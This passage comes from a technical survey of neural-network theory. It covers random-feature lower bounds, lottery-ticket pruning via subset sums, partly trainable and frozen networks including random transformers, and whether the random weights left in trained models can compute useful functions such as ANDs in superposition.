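$$\sum_{j=0}^{r}\Big[\max(0,\,j-q+\zeta)-\max\!\big(0,\,j-\tfrac12-q+\zeta\big)\Big]=\tfrac12\max(0,\,r-q)+\mathbb 1[q\le r]\,\max(0,\zeta).$$

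For $j<q$ both neurons in a pair are off, and for $j>q$ both are on and their outputs differ by 1/2. At $j=q$ the first neuron is at its threshold, so its output is $\max(0,\zeta)$, while the second is off. For example, with $r=5$, $q=3$ and $\zeta=0.02$ the sum is 1.02, of which 1 comes from the count and 0.02 from the initial weights.

The term $\max(0,\zeta)=\max(0,w_0\cdot z)$ is an ordinary random ReLU feature, and the learned count switches it off when $q>r$. The other term depends only on the count. Barzilai gives each neuron a readout weight proportional to a coefficient $\alpha(w_0)$ that averages to zero over the random draw of $w_0$, so the terms that depend only on the count cancel. He also chooses $\alpha$ so that, up to a scaling factor, the average of $\alpha(w_0)\max(0,w_0\cdot z)$ is $P(z)$. (Each neuron has its own $w_0$ and a random bias, so the identity holds on average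 over many neurons with biases close to the required values.)

The counting part greatly lowers the polynomial's degree. Without a cutoff, $P$ would have to be small for anything from 1 to $m^2$ violations, which takes a degree of about $m\log(m/\epsilon)$. With the cutoff, the degree is only about $\sqrt r\,\log(m/\epsilon)$, but a smaller $r$ needs a larger set $U$, which the noise is less likely to pick out. The best compromise is $r\approx m^{4/3}$. The degree and the low probability of picking out $U$ then each contribute an exponent of about $m^{2/3}$, which explains the training time. The model still needs an extremely large number of random features, as expected for a polynomial of high degree.

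This is a proved case in which the leftover random weights help the network. Nothing shrinks or cancels the initial weights $w_0$, so each neuron contains them in full alongside the learned weights. Deleting $w_0$ from every neuron, while keeping the biases and readout from Barzilai's proof, would make each block's contribution average out to zero. Only the constant −1 in the readout would remain, so the model would output −1 on every input.

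For $m=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the residue's standard deviation is at most about two millionths, while the learned changes have size 1. The residue still matters here because the much larger contributions from the counts cancel, so the readout can use it.

However, the proof only shows that a good readout of this kind exists. The second stage finds a readout with nearly as low a loss, but that readout might depend on the initial weights less or in a different way. Barzilai also doesn't prove that the counts alone would be insufficient if one deleted $w_0$ and retrained the readout.

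### Exact and approximate features

Barzilai's comparison lets the trained network misclassify a fraction $\epsilon$ of the inputs but requires that the fixed features allow a correct sign on every input for every target. Kamath and colleagues give examples in which tolerating a few errors exponentially reduces the number of features needed.

For the same reason, Karchmer and Malach's theorem would be compatible with Barzilai's even if its proof were complete. Patel's learner implies that the class has a statistical query dimension of at most $2^{\tilde O(m^{2/3})}$. Karchmer and Malach's bound would then imply that this many random features, up to a constant factor in the exponent, approximate most of the targets. But Barzilai's lower bound of $2^{\Omega(m)}$ applies to features that represent all the targets exactly.

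Whether a result covers most targets or all of them matters less than whether the representation is approximate or exact. If a bound on the number of features holds for every prior over a finite class of targets, then by the minimax theorem there is a single distribution over feature maps that works for every target, with an expected error of at most $\epsilon+\delta$.

Karchmer and Malach's theorem doesn't apply directly to Barzilai's algorithm. The theorem requires batches so large that rounding hides the sampling error. In the first stage of Barzilai's algorithm, the direction of a neuron's update depends on which few examples the noise switched on, and the same rounding would erase that update.

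Barzilai's own proof shows that approximate fixed features can match his network if whoever designs them knows the input distribution. Draw a batch of inputs without labels. For every block, every small subset $U$ of the batch and every product of up to about $m^{2/3}\log(m/\epsilon)$ bits from the block, define a feature that equals the product when $q\le r$ and zero otherwise. The total number of features is again

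$$\exp\!\big(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\epsilon))\big).$$

For any target, the batch contains suitable subsets with high probability, and a readout can form the same approximation as in Barzilai's proof. Labels help training choose among these features, but listing them all doesn't require labels. On this class, learned features therefore have at most a polynomial advantage over approximate features tailored to the inputs.

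The answer is less clear if the rule for generating the features must be fixed before the input distribution is chosen. Nobody has proved a distribution-free separation from random-feature models that are allowed some error. For this class, a proof would have to show that approximation requires far more than $\exp(m^{2/3})$ features. As with parities, Alman and Williams's conversion would turn such a proof into the first super-polynomial lower bound on depth-2 threshold circuits for an explicit function.

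## Random weights that are pruned, combined with trained neurons or read nonlinearly

The lower bounds for random-feature models assume that the hidden weights stay frozen and only a linear readout is trained. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions by deleting some random weights, training a few neurons, adding a trained nonlinear neuron at the output, or training the inputs that a frozen network receives. In most of these cases, the network can compute functions that a random-feature model of similar size can't, although nearly all the weights it uses still have their initial random values.

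### Deleting neurons and deleting weights

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis of Frankle and Carbin, a large, randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that can reach the full network's accuracy when trained alone. In the strong version, some subnetwork already performs well with its random weights, so learning consists only of deciding what to delete.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved the strong version for ReLU networks when learning may delete individual weights. Deleting whole neurons is much weaker. Suppose that a two-layer network has random hidden weights $w_i$ and random readout weights $u_i$ between −1 and 1, and that only the neurons in a set $S$ remain. The network then computes a multiple of

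$$\sum_{i\in S}u_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x).$$

This is a random-feature model whose readout weights are zero outside $S$, so it can't efficiently approximate a single ReLU neuron to high accuracy either.

The converse also holds. If a random-feature model with moderate readout weights fits a target, a polynomially wider random network fits it after neuron deletion and rescaling. The proof divides the wide network into many independent copies of the smaller model and keeps only the neurons in each copy whose random readout weight is close to the desired one. If 5% of the neurons are kept, the average over the copies is about 5% of the desired function, so multiplying by 20 corrects the scale.

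Deleting individual weights is more powerful because it changes the weight vector inside the ReLU. Suppose the target is one neuron with 1,000 weights of equal size and various signs. A random Gaussian weight vector typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with the target's weight vector. Deleting every random weight whose sign differs from that of the corresponding target weight leaves about 500 weights and raises the cosine to about 0.56. The cosine after deletion stays near 0.56 in any high dimension $d$, whereas without deletion it shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$.

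Malach and colleagues show that pruning can do far better than this when the random network has an additional layer. For any target network with suitably bounded weights, a random network of twice the depth and polynomial width will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork that closely approximates the target on every input in the unit ball. For a two-layer target, three random layers are enough.

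Their construction uses the identity

$$w\,x_i=\max(0,\,w\,x_i)-\max(0,\,-w\,x_i).$$

To reproduce one weight $w$ of the target, the construction uses two random neurons. The first has a weight on $x_i$ close to $w$ and an outgoing weight close to 1. The second has corresponding weights close to $-w$ and −1. Pruning deletes all the other weights of both neurons, which leaves a network with as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor. However, to match one weight to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, the formal proof draws about 850,000 hidden neurons.

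### Matching a weight with a sum of random numbers

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, greatly reduced this cost by matching each weight with a sum of several random numbers. For example, suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random draw produced

$$0.83,\quad 0.58,\quad 0.21,\quad -0.14,\quad -0.47,\quad -0.92.$$

The closest single number is 0.21, which is off by 0.16. But $0.83-0.47=0.36$, which is off by only 0.01. Six numbers have 64 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count. With 21 numbers there are about two million subsets, and the sum of the best one is typically off by about one millionth.

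By a theorem of Lueker, a set of

$$n\ge C\log\frac{2}{\min(\epsilon,\delta)}$$

uniform random numbers between −1 and 1 is enough, where $C$ is a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every target between −1/2 and 1/2 is then within $\epsilon$ of some subset's sum. In a ReLU network, the numbers to be added are products of an incoming and an outgoing weight. Neurons with a positive incoming weight handle positive inputs, and the others handle negative inputs. All the neurons in a target layer can choose their subsets from the same random hidden units, which keeps the network from growing further.

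For a target of width $d$ and depth $l$, Pensia and colleagues need a random network of depth $2l$ and a width of order

$$d\,\log\frac{d\,l}{\min(\epsilon,\delta)}.$$

The earlier proof needed a width of about $d^5l^2/\epsilon^2$. With $d=100$, $l=2$ and $\epsilon=\delta=0.01$, that is $4\times10^{14}$, ignoring the older bound's constants and logarithms, compared with about 1,000 for the newer bound. Each additional decimal place of accuracy adds only a fixed number of random weights per target weight. Under Gaussian inputs, by contrast, random features fail on a single neuron precisely when the required accuracy is very high.

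Pensia and colleagues tested the method on a network with 397,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. For each weight, they drew about 21 random numbers and used an optimization program to find the best subset. The reconstructed network had the same test accuracy as the original, 97.19%. It used 3,725,871 random numbers, or 9.4 per weight, presumably counting only those the program kept. The search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

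Subset sums keep a large share of the random weights, so the resulting subnetworks aren't sparse. Keeping fewer weights requires a larger random network. Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024) analyzed this trade-off in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by requiring each subset to contain exactly $k$ of the $n$ numbers. For a target of 0.37 and an error of at most 0.01, there is on average about one suitable subset when keeping one number out of 100, two out of 17 or five out of 10.

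Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended the result to attention, the part of a transformer that compares positions in a sequence. Deleting entries of one random matrix can't approximate an arbitrary matrix, because each entry must be either its random value or zero. But attention compares two inputs $x$ and $x'$ through

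$$x^\top W_QW_K^\top x',$$

and the product $W_QW_K^\top$ contains sums of products of random numbers. Deleting entries of both matrices can therefore approximate any target product. The inner dimension of the matrices must exceed the input dimension by a logarithmic factor, and no additional layers are needed. The theorem also covers whole transformers if they have no normalization layers.

### A mask contains what the network has learned

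These results do not show that random weights already compute the target, because the choice of weights to delete, called a mask, depends on the target. The mask must contain enough information to distinguish that target from all the others. In the sign-matching example, choosing the mask requires knowing the signs of all 1,000 target weights.

Pensia and colleagues' lower bound makes this quantitative. A random network with $N$ weights has at most $2^N$ masks. Suppose the target has 10,000 weights and each can take 100 distinguishable values, all of which change the function. Then there are

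$$100^{10{,}000}\approx2^{66{,}400}$$

possible targets, and the network needs at least 66,400 random weights to provide a different mask for each. This count doesn't depend on the distribution of the random weights, because the network is the same for all targets and only the mask distinguishes them. The formal theorem gives a lower bound of order $d^2\log(1/\epsilon)$ random weights for linear targets with $d^2$ weights, so for networks of constant depth the logarithmic width is close to optimal.

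Pruning weights with a mask can change the features themselves, which a linear readout cannot do. A single random neuron with 100 incoming weights has $2^{100}$ masks and so contains about $10^{30}$ possible features, but the lower bounds for random features count it as one.

Finding a good mask can be as hard as training. Malach and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm for finding the best mask in a random three-layer network would also approximate the best two-layer network for any data, which is computationally hard under standard assumptions. Practical methods assign each weight a score, adjust the scores by backpropagation and keep the highest-scoring weights. Natale and colleagues note that this generally takes at least as much computation as ordinary training and that nobody knows how to find good subnetworks reliably.

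Masks learned this way reflect the data. *Double-Scoring* (2026) reports that masks for related tasks overlap substantially when the tasks share a frozen random network. A second model can then learn to predict a good mask for a new task directly from that task's dataset.

### Training some of the neurons

*Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which a proportion $P$ of the neurons in each hidden layer is trainable. The rest keep their random incoming weights, and the whole readout is trainable. Setting $P=0$ gives a random-feature model, and $P=1$ gives an ordinary network. This design puts random and learned weights in separate neurons, unlike Barzilai's counting neuron, which has both in the same unit.

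The theory for two-layer networks measures how well a distribution of hidden weights suits a given class of targets. There is a best distribution for the class, and the mismatch $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which the actual distribution undersamples any region compared with the best one. A perfect match has $\kappa=1$. If the frozen neurons have mismatch $\kappa_0$ and the trainable ones $\kappa_1$, the combined mismatch $\kappa_P$ satisfies

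$$\frac1{\kappa_P}=\frac P{\kappa_1}+\frac{1-P}{\kappa_0}.$$

With $m$ hidden neurons, the squared error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$\left(\frac{m}{\kappa_P\,\log(m/\delta)}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ describes how fast the eigenvalues of the class's kernel decrease. The ratio $m/\kappa_P$ acts as an effective number of neurons. Each frozen neuron counts as $1/\kappa_0$ of a well-placed one.

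He and colleagues work this out for ReLU neurons on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. They multiply the random biases by an initialization scale $\tau$, then normalize each neuron's weights and bias together to length one. A large $\tau$ makes most of the frozen neurons nearly useless. For $d=5$ and $\tau=10$, only about one neuron in six has its kink on the sphere. The others are always off or always on, and those always on compute affine functions.

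In this setting $\alpha=(d+2)/(d-1)=7/4$, and He and colleagues use

$$\kappa_0=\frac{4\sqrt2\,\tau\,(d+1)}{d}\approx67.9,\qquad \kappa_1=1.$$

In a network with 1,000 neurons, the bound then changes as follows:

| Trainable neurons | Effective number of neurons | Error bound relative to the all-frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 41 | 55 | 0.099 |
| 200 | 212 | 0.0094 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0006 |

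Making about 4.1% of the neurons trainable achieves 90% of the total reduction in the bound. The frozen neurons together contribute only as much as 15 trainable ones, so adding 41 trainable neurons nearly quadruples the effective number. With $\alpha=7/4$, this reduces the bound tenfold.

The 90% figure makes partial training look better than it is, because it measures the reduction on a linear scale, where any tenfold improvement counts as about 90%. The bound with 4.1% trainable neurons is still about 160 times the bound for the fully trainable network.

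The threshold of 4.1% also depends on a generous value for $\kappa_0$. He and colleagues prove that, for fine approximations, the actual mismatch is between about 17 and 34. Using those values in the same formula raises the threshold to between 8% and 16%. Partial training helps less with a better initialization. For $d=20$, the paper's threshold is about 10% at $\tau=10$ but 56% at $\tau=1$.

More importantly, the "trainable" weights in the theory are drawn at random, not learned by gradient descent. They come from the best distribution for the whole class of targets, and the same draw has to work for every target in the class, so they are still fixed features in the terminology used here. The theorem shows that a few well-placed random features can compensate for many badly placed ones, but it can't show the advantage of adapting features to one target. The class also excludes a single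 ReLU neuron with its kink on the sphere.

A three-layer example comes closer to showing what adaptation can do. The inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]^3$, and the target is

$$\big(x_2^2-\tfrac13\big)+\tfrac12\big(x_3^2-\tfrac13\big).$$

The first hidden layer has 20 neurons in ten pairs, and each pair feeds its own block of 20 frozen neurons in the second layer. Nearly all the frozen first-layer neurons depend on the irrelevant coordinate $x_1$, because the initialization chooses it with probability 0.9998. One trainable pair can compute

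$$|x_2|=\max(0,x_2)+\max(0,-x_2),$$

and a second pair can compute $|x_3|$. The frozen neurons above them have random biases, so they place kinks at different values of $|x_2|$ and $|x_3|$, and the readout can combine them into good approximations of the two squares.

With no trainable neurons, the error bound is 1/9, the mean square of the target. Two trainable neurons reduce it to 0.0222, which is almost exactly the mean square of the missing $x_3$ term, and four reduce it to $2.8\times10^{-5}$. A two-layer network with the same 220 hidden neurons, four of them trainable, has a bound of $1.4\times10^{-3}$. Both figures are upper bounds from explicit constructions, and the two-layer one doesn't use its frozen neurons, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, the example shows how frozen neurons that are useless on their original inputs can become useful when a few trained neurons give them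 better inputs.

### Experiments with partly trained networks

He and colleagues also trained networks of up to 15 layers on functions of one or two variables. Most of the networks improved quickly as the first few neurons in each layer became trainable and more slowly after that. With five layers of tanh or GELU units, training one eighth of the neurons achieved more than 95% of the total reduction in training loss on all three targets.

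Again, a network can score high on this percentage and still have a much larger loss than the fully trainable network. On a target made of five waves, the tanh network had a loss of 0.62 with all hidden neurons frozen and 0.00033 with all of them trainable. Training one eighth of the neurons achieved 95.5% of this reduction, which leaves a loss of about 0.028, or 85 times that of the fully trainable network. ReLU networks with two or three layers didn't fit this target well even with full training.

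In another comparison, each hidden layer of a six-layer network had 32 trainable neurons and a varying number of frozen ones:

| Frozen neurons per layer | Training loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| 32 | $4.8\times10^{-6}$ |
| 96 | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ |
| 224 | $9.5\times10^{-7}$ |

Adding frozen neurons reduced the loss by up to 94%. Part of this improvement may come from additional trained weights, because the frozen neurons give each trainable neuron more inputs and enlarge the readout. The experiments measured only training loss, so they don't show how well the networks generalize. The targets also had too few input variables to test the high-dimensional separations.

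### One nonlinear neuron on top of a frozen layer

A linear readout can be the main limitation even when the frozen features contain the necessary information. Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, studied ball indicators, functions that equal 1 if $\|x\|\le\lambda$ and 0 otherwise. Their network is

$$\mathrm{clip}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^r u_j\,\mathrm{erf}(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{clip}(z)=\min(\max(0,z),1).$$

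The hidden weights and biases stay at their random initial values. Gradient descent trains only the output neuron's weights $u_j$, but the error signal passes through the clipping.

An average over random units shows why the clipping helps. If $w$ has independent standard normal entries, then

$$\mathbb E_w[\mathrm{erf}(w\cdot x+b)]=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{1+2\|x\|^2}}\right).$$

For $b=1$, this average is 0.59 at radius 1, 0.45 at radius 1.5 and 0.36 at radius 2. It decreases smoothly as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. Subtracting its value at radius 1.5, multiplying by 100 and clipping the result to $[0,1]$ gives a function that is 1 up to a radius of about 1.45 and 0 beyond 1.5, which is close to a ball indicator.

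The frozen layer only has to provide the smooth function. An average over 100,000 random units does this with a typical error of about 0.002 at any given input, whatever the dimension. Other random units can approximate the constant that has to be subtracted. Without the clipping, a linear readout would have to build the sharp edge of the ball from functions that each vary in only one direction.

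Safran and Lee prove that, for rotationally symmetric input distributions that meet mild conditions, gradient descent finds suitable output weights with high probability. The width, the number of examples and the number of steps are polynomial in the dimension and the inverse error. With the hidden layer frozen, the task amounts to training a single neuron on random features, although the target isn't exactly a neuron of that form.

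Their lower bounds apply to two-layer networks with a linear readout, even when all the weights can be trained. For a certain heavy-tailed distribution and some radius between 1 and 2, every such network has squared error at least $c/d^4$, for a positive constant $c$, unless its width is exponential in $d$. So one trained nonlinear neuron on top of frozen random weights can do something that a two-layer network with learned features and a linear readout can't do efficiently.

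The accuracy involved is again high, since $1/d^4$ is $10^{-8}$ for $d=100$. A second lower bound uses a distribution of bounded inputs, for which a two-layer network needs width or weights exponential in $d$ or in $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ to reach a squared error of $\epsilon$. Safran and Lee conclude that standard gradient descent on such a network can't efficiently get beyond a constant accuracy, while their network learns the same targets.

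### Training the inputs of a frozen transformer

Parameters before the random layers can also be trained. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the interior of randomly initialized transformers, including all the attention and feed-forward weights. They trained only the embeddings, which turn each token and its position into a vector, and the unembedding, a linear readout that scores the possible next tokens.

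They used four algorithmic tasks. In modular addition, the model adds two numbers modulo 199. In the needle-in-a-haystack task, it receives a list of up to 30 markers with values and must return the value of one marker. The other tasks are adding two ten-digit numbers and deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The scores below are median test accuracies over ten runs with two-layer transformers of width 1,024:

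| Task | Train the unembedding only | Train embeddings and unembedding | Train everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Needle in a haystack | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The first column shows results for a random-feature model. On modular addition it does no better than guessing, which would be right one time in 199, or 0.5%. The same network, with its interior weights still random, solves the task perfectly once its embeddings are also trained. A fully trained LSTM, an older type of sequence model, reached only 53.0% on ten-digit addition.

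Trained embeddings are outside the scope of the lower bounds because they effectively change the hidden weights. In the simplest case, put a trained matrix $A$ in front of a frozen random neuron with weights $w$. The neuron then receives

$$w\cdot(Ax)=(A^\top w)\cdot x,$$

so it acts on $x$ with the weight vector $A^\top w$, which depends on what $A$ has learned. If the target depends only on the direction $\theta$, training can choose $A=\theta\theta^\top$. Every random neuron then points along $\theta$ or $-\theta$, and with random biases the layer can fit any reasonable function of $\theta\cdot x$. One trained matrix thus changes the features of an entire frozen layer.

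Zhong and Andreas similarly found that training their transformers confined the computation to a small subspace in which the random layers already did something useful. In modular addition, ten directions out of 1,024 accounted for 73% of the variance of the embeddings and 64% of the variance after the first layer in the frozen model, compared with 42% and 22% in the fully trained model. The ten most variable individual neurons accounted for only about 3% of the variance in the frozen model, so the computation was spread across neurons, unlike in the subnetworks that pruning selects.

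The learned embeddings for modular addition arranged the numbers in circles, as those of fully trained models do. On the needle task, each value attended to its marker in the frozen attention layers, and the final marker attended to the matching value, which is a common pattern in trained models.

The frozen interior needs to be wide for this to work. At width 16, training only the embeddings and unembedding gave 1.3% on modular addition, compared with 97.2% for full training. Zhong and Andreas also had frozen transformers of width 512 imitate small random transformers with altered weight scales. The error rose sharply as the imitated model's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. This fits their explanation that a frozen transformer can only imitate computations that need few dimensions.

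Frozen transformers also did poorly at memorization. When random pairs of numbers were each assigned a random number as the answer, a frozen model of width 128 memorized 4.5% of the answers and a fully trained one memorized 80.5%. Part of the difference comes from the frozen model having fewer trainable weights, but it also stored only 0.41 bits per trainable weight, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained model.

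On a dataset of simple children's stories, the frozen model reached a loss of 2.64 with about 10 million trainable weights. A fully trained model with about 0.7 million did roughly as well, and the best fully trained models reached 1.35. Text from the frozen model was mostly grammatical and stayed on topic but made little sense. Frozen models with two layers did better than those with four.

A transformer can even have random embeddings and a random output map and still receive information about the target through its prompt. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a prompt can make such a transformer reproduce the Nadaraya–Watson estimator,

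$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)},$$

which predicts a weighted average of known labels $y_i$, with larger weights for examples $x_i$ that resemble the new input $x$. Attention suits this task because it also computes weighted averages.

The counting argument for kernel methods also applies to this estimator, unless the example inputs in the prompt depend on the target, as their labels do.

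## Whether the theorems limit leftover random weights in trained models

If random features are inefficient, perhaps the random part left in a trained network's weights can't compute much, and people who study the network can treat it as noise. Nobody seems to have explicitly published or disputed this inference. The closest statement is in a paper on pruning, *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (2023), which says the random components of the weights "do not contain any valuable information". It bases this on a statistical model of the final weights, not on separation theorems.

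Written out, the inference needs five premises:

1. The residue is independent of the task, like the features in the theorems.
2. The rest of the network reads the residue's output linearly.
3. The functions that the model needs are hard for random features, because they have a high degree or are steep in many directions.
4. The width of the model is far below exponential.
5. What matters is high accuracy in squared error.

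### Is the residue independent of the task?

The initial weights are drawn independently of the task, but they can affect which neurons the network ends up using after training. In Barzilai's proof, a hidden neuron is useful only if its initial bias lies in a certain range, its initial weight vector is short and its initial readout weight is positive. The noise in training must also select suitable examples. For blocks of a million bits, the proof guarantees only that at least 0.06% of the neurons meet the conditions on the initial values.

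The lower bounds still apply when selecting whole units, for the same reason they apply when deleting neurons. Selection also helps very little in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.06 with a given direction, compared with about 0.46 in 64 dimensions.

Yehudai and Shamir assume that features come from a distribution fixed in advance. This assumption fails in a more important way when a unit's trained weights combine its random initial weights with a learned change. The gradient for a hidden unit depends on its initial weights, so the two parts are usually related. For example, when training uses the second derivatives of the target, a unit with initial weights $w_i$ moves along $Hw_i$. The ReLU is then applied to a sum of $w_i$ and $Hw_i$, and the distribution of this feature is not fixed in advance because $H$ depends on the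 target.

### Trained layers before and after

Consider a layer of 16,384 ReLU units that receives 4,096 numbers. Many transformers have feed-forward layers with this four-to-one ratio. Suppose that the hidden weights are pure residue and that the inputs are Gaussian. The products $x_ix_j$ and the functions $(x_i^2-1)/\sqrt2$ are orthonormal, and there are

$$\frac{4{,}096\times4{,}097}{2}=8{,}390{,}656$$

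of them. By the counting lemma, the best readouts capture on average at most 0.2% of each function's mean square. If the random weights favor no direction, the same limit applies to the expected result for a single product such as $x_1x_2$. A layer of leftover weights is therefore nearly useless for multiplying pairs of its raw inputs.

Now suppose trained weights in earlier layers select 64 directions, so the random layer's input varies only along those. Only 2,080 of these quadratic functions remain, so the counting argument no longer rules out a fit.

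Whether the layer actually achieves one depends on its kernel's eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. A standard approximation solves

$$\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\nu}=r$$

for $\nu$, where $r$ is the width, and predicts that the best readout leaves a fraction $\nu/(\lambda+\nu)$ of a target with eigenvalue $\lambda$. For ReLUs without biases, this gives an error of about 2% on the quadratics in 64 directions. In the full 4,096 dimensions, the same formula leaves 99.9%.

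The directions have to be selected before the random layer. A learned change in the same weight matrix doesn't help, because the leftover random weights still contribute $w_0\cdot x$, which includes all 4,096 coordinates. But earlier layers are trained in any ordinary network, and He and colleagues note that the outputs of frozen neurons can change as those layers change. The unselected directions don't have to vanish completely, because the effective dimension is what matters.

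Deleting the random layer would delete the products, so the layer isn't noise. This is true even if, as a defender of the inference could argue, the trained weights do the difficult part by finding the 64 directions.

The theorems concern a linear readout, but the next layer in a deep network applies its own nonlinearity. The ball-indicator example showed that one trained nonlinear neuron on top of a frozen layer can do what a linear readout can't do efficiently.

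### Which functions the model needs

The limits from counting depend heavily on the degree of the function and the number of directions. For the layer of 16,384 units, the largest share of a function's mean square that the best readouts can capture on average is as follows:

| Directions in which the input varies | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.2% | 0.00014% | 0.00000014% |
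| 256 | 50% | 0.6% | 0.009% |
| 64 | no limit | 36% | 2% |
| 16 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Each entry is the width divided by the number of orthonormal polynomials of that degree. The table supports the inference for layers whose inputs vary in hundreds of directions and that must compute anything beyond quadratics. It provides little evidence about layers whose inputs vary in only a few directions.

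No one knows which rows and columns describe the layers of a real language model. The complete function from input to output may well have a high degree, but no single layer's function needs to. If each layer computes quadratic functions of the previous layer's output, ten layers can reach degree 1,024. A proof that the complete function is hard for one layer of random features therefore doesn't show that any single layer's function is hard for one.

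But some tasks probably do need functions that random weights handle badly. Frozen transformers did poorly at memorizing arbitrary answers, and a model that stores many facts presumably relies on learned weights to do so.

The width of any real model is far below $e^{4096}$, so the premise about width holds for functions that are steep in thousands of directions. But the exponent depends on the effective dimension. With 16 relevant bits there are only 65,536 parities, four times the width of the layer in the example.

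### Fifty million ANDs from one random layer

Sparse inputs pose the most serious problem for the inference. Many researchers think that a model's activations represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, and that only a few of these features are active on any input. (A feature in this sense is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and not a hidden unit's function.)

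In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied layers that must compute the logical AND of every pair of $m$ such properties. They proved that a layer of ReLUs with random Gaussian weights and no biases already does this. Suppose at most $s$ of the $m$ input bits are 1, for a fixed $s$. With a width of about $1/\epsilon^2$, up to powers of $\log m$, there is a high probability that every pair has a linear readout within $\epsilon$ of the right answer on every allowed input.

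The readout for bits $j$ and $k$ gives a positive coefficient to each hidden unit whose random weights on the two bits have the same sign, and a negative coefficient of equal size to each of the others. If both bits are on, the two weights reinforce each other in the units with a positive coefficient and partly cancel in the rest. With standard normal weights and three active bits, the average output is 0.86 in the first group and 0.52 in the second, and the readout detects the difference. If either bit is off, its weight doesn't affect any unit's output, so the positive and negative terms cancel on average.

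For example, suppose a random layer of 16,384 units receives 10,000 input bits, exactly three of which are on. The bits form 49,995,000 pairs. Each pair's readout, scaled to average 1 when both bits are on, has a typical error of about 0.057. An error of 1/2 would be almost nine standard deviations, so rounding to the nearer of 0 and 1 almost always gives the right answer.

This is consistent with the counting lemma, even though there are about 3,000 times as many targets as units and the targets are nearly orthogonal. The lemma implies that no choice of readouts can bring the average squared error more than 0.06% below that of always outputting zero. A given pair is on together in only about 6 of every 100 million inputs, so always outputting zero has a squared error of just $6\times10^{-8}$. The readout's small errors occur on every input and average 0.003 when squared, about 54,000 times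 as much.

The readout that gets nearly every answer right therefore has a much larger squared error than one that detects nothing. The premise about squared error fails here, so the theorem's limit does not apply. A later ReLU with a suitable threshold can remove the small errors and keep the detections.

This result requires sparsity. The typical error is roughly $2.8\,s$ divided by the square root of the width, so with 20 active bits it would be about 0.43, and rounding would often fail. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may not all be sparse or binary.

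The result also extends to inputs that are already in superposition, where a random layer receives a sum of nearly perpendicular feature vectors. The inputs must have about the same length, but two additional layers can ensure this.

A long stack of such layers wouldn't work, because errors can grow exponentially from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate AND layers with specially designed error-correcting layers. A network of width $d$ can then emulate logic circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Adler and Shavit get close to $d^2$ by thresholding after every stage. These networks have designed weights, so they don't show that residue alone could carry out a long computation.

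### How the required dimension depends on the kind of error

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives exact thresholds for a related problem. A sum of random Gaussian vectors stores $m$ bits, $k$ of them on, and a separate threshold unit for each AND reads this sum directly. The random weights only store the bits, and the nonlinearity is in the readout.

To leading order, the dimension required for all pairwise ANDs depends on the definition of success and on the bias of the threshold units:

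| Definition of success | Bias halfway between the two answers | Best bias |
|---|---|---|
| the expected number of errors goes to zero | $16\,k\log m$ | $4\,k\log m$ |
| the probability of any error goes to zero | $8\,k\log m$ | $2\,k\log m$ |

These entries assume that $\log k$ is small compared with $\log m$. For 20 active bits out of a million, the full formulas give a narrower range, from about 3,200 to 5,400 dimensions.

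The two definitions differ because the ANDs share stored vectors, so one unlucky draw can cause many errors at once. This raises the expected number of errors more than the probability of having any. The separation theorems use squared error instead of either definition.

### Available but perhaps unused

The theorem about random ANDs can also be used to defend treating the residue as noise. In the example, a random layer makes 50 million ANDs available, but a next layer of ordinary width can threshold only a small share of them individually. Hänni and colleagues warn that a linear probe may therefore detect a property in a model's activations even though the model never uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also cautions that decoding a property doesn't show that later layers use it.

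A model that needs only a few ANDs can easily compute them without random weights, using one learned unit for each. The unit computes $\max(0,x_j+x_k-1)$, which is exactly the AND of the bits $x_j$ and $x_k$.

In training experiments, networks don't always take this route. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to output the ANDs of all pairs of 100 bits, usually with three bits on and 1,000 hidden units. Each unit's hidden weights converged to two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, in a pattern that looked random. Every unit contributed to every output, even when the layer was wide enough to give each AND its own unit.

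Freezing the first layer at random values led to a similar readout, and learning the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. In some networks with ten or more active bits, especially those with no more than 100 hidden units, the hidden weights stayed at their initial values and only the readout changed, so the entire hidden layer consisted of leftover random weights. However, these networks had to output every AND, which real models presumably don't.

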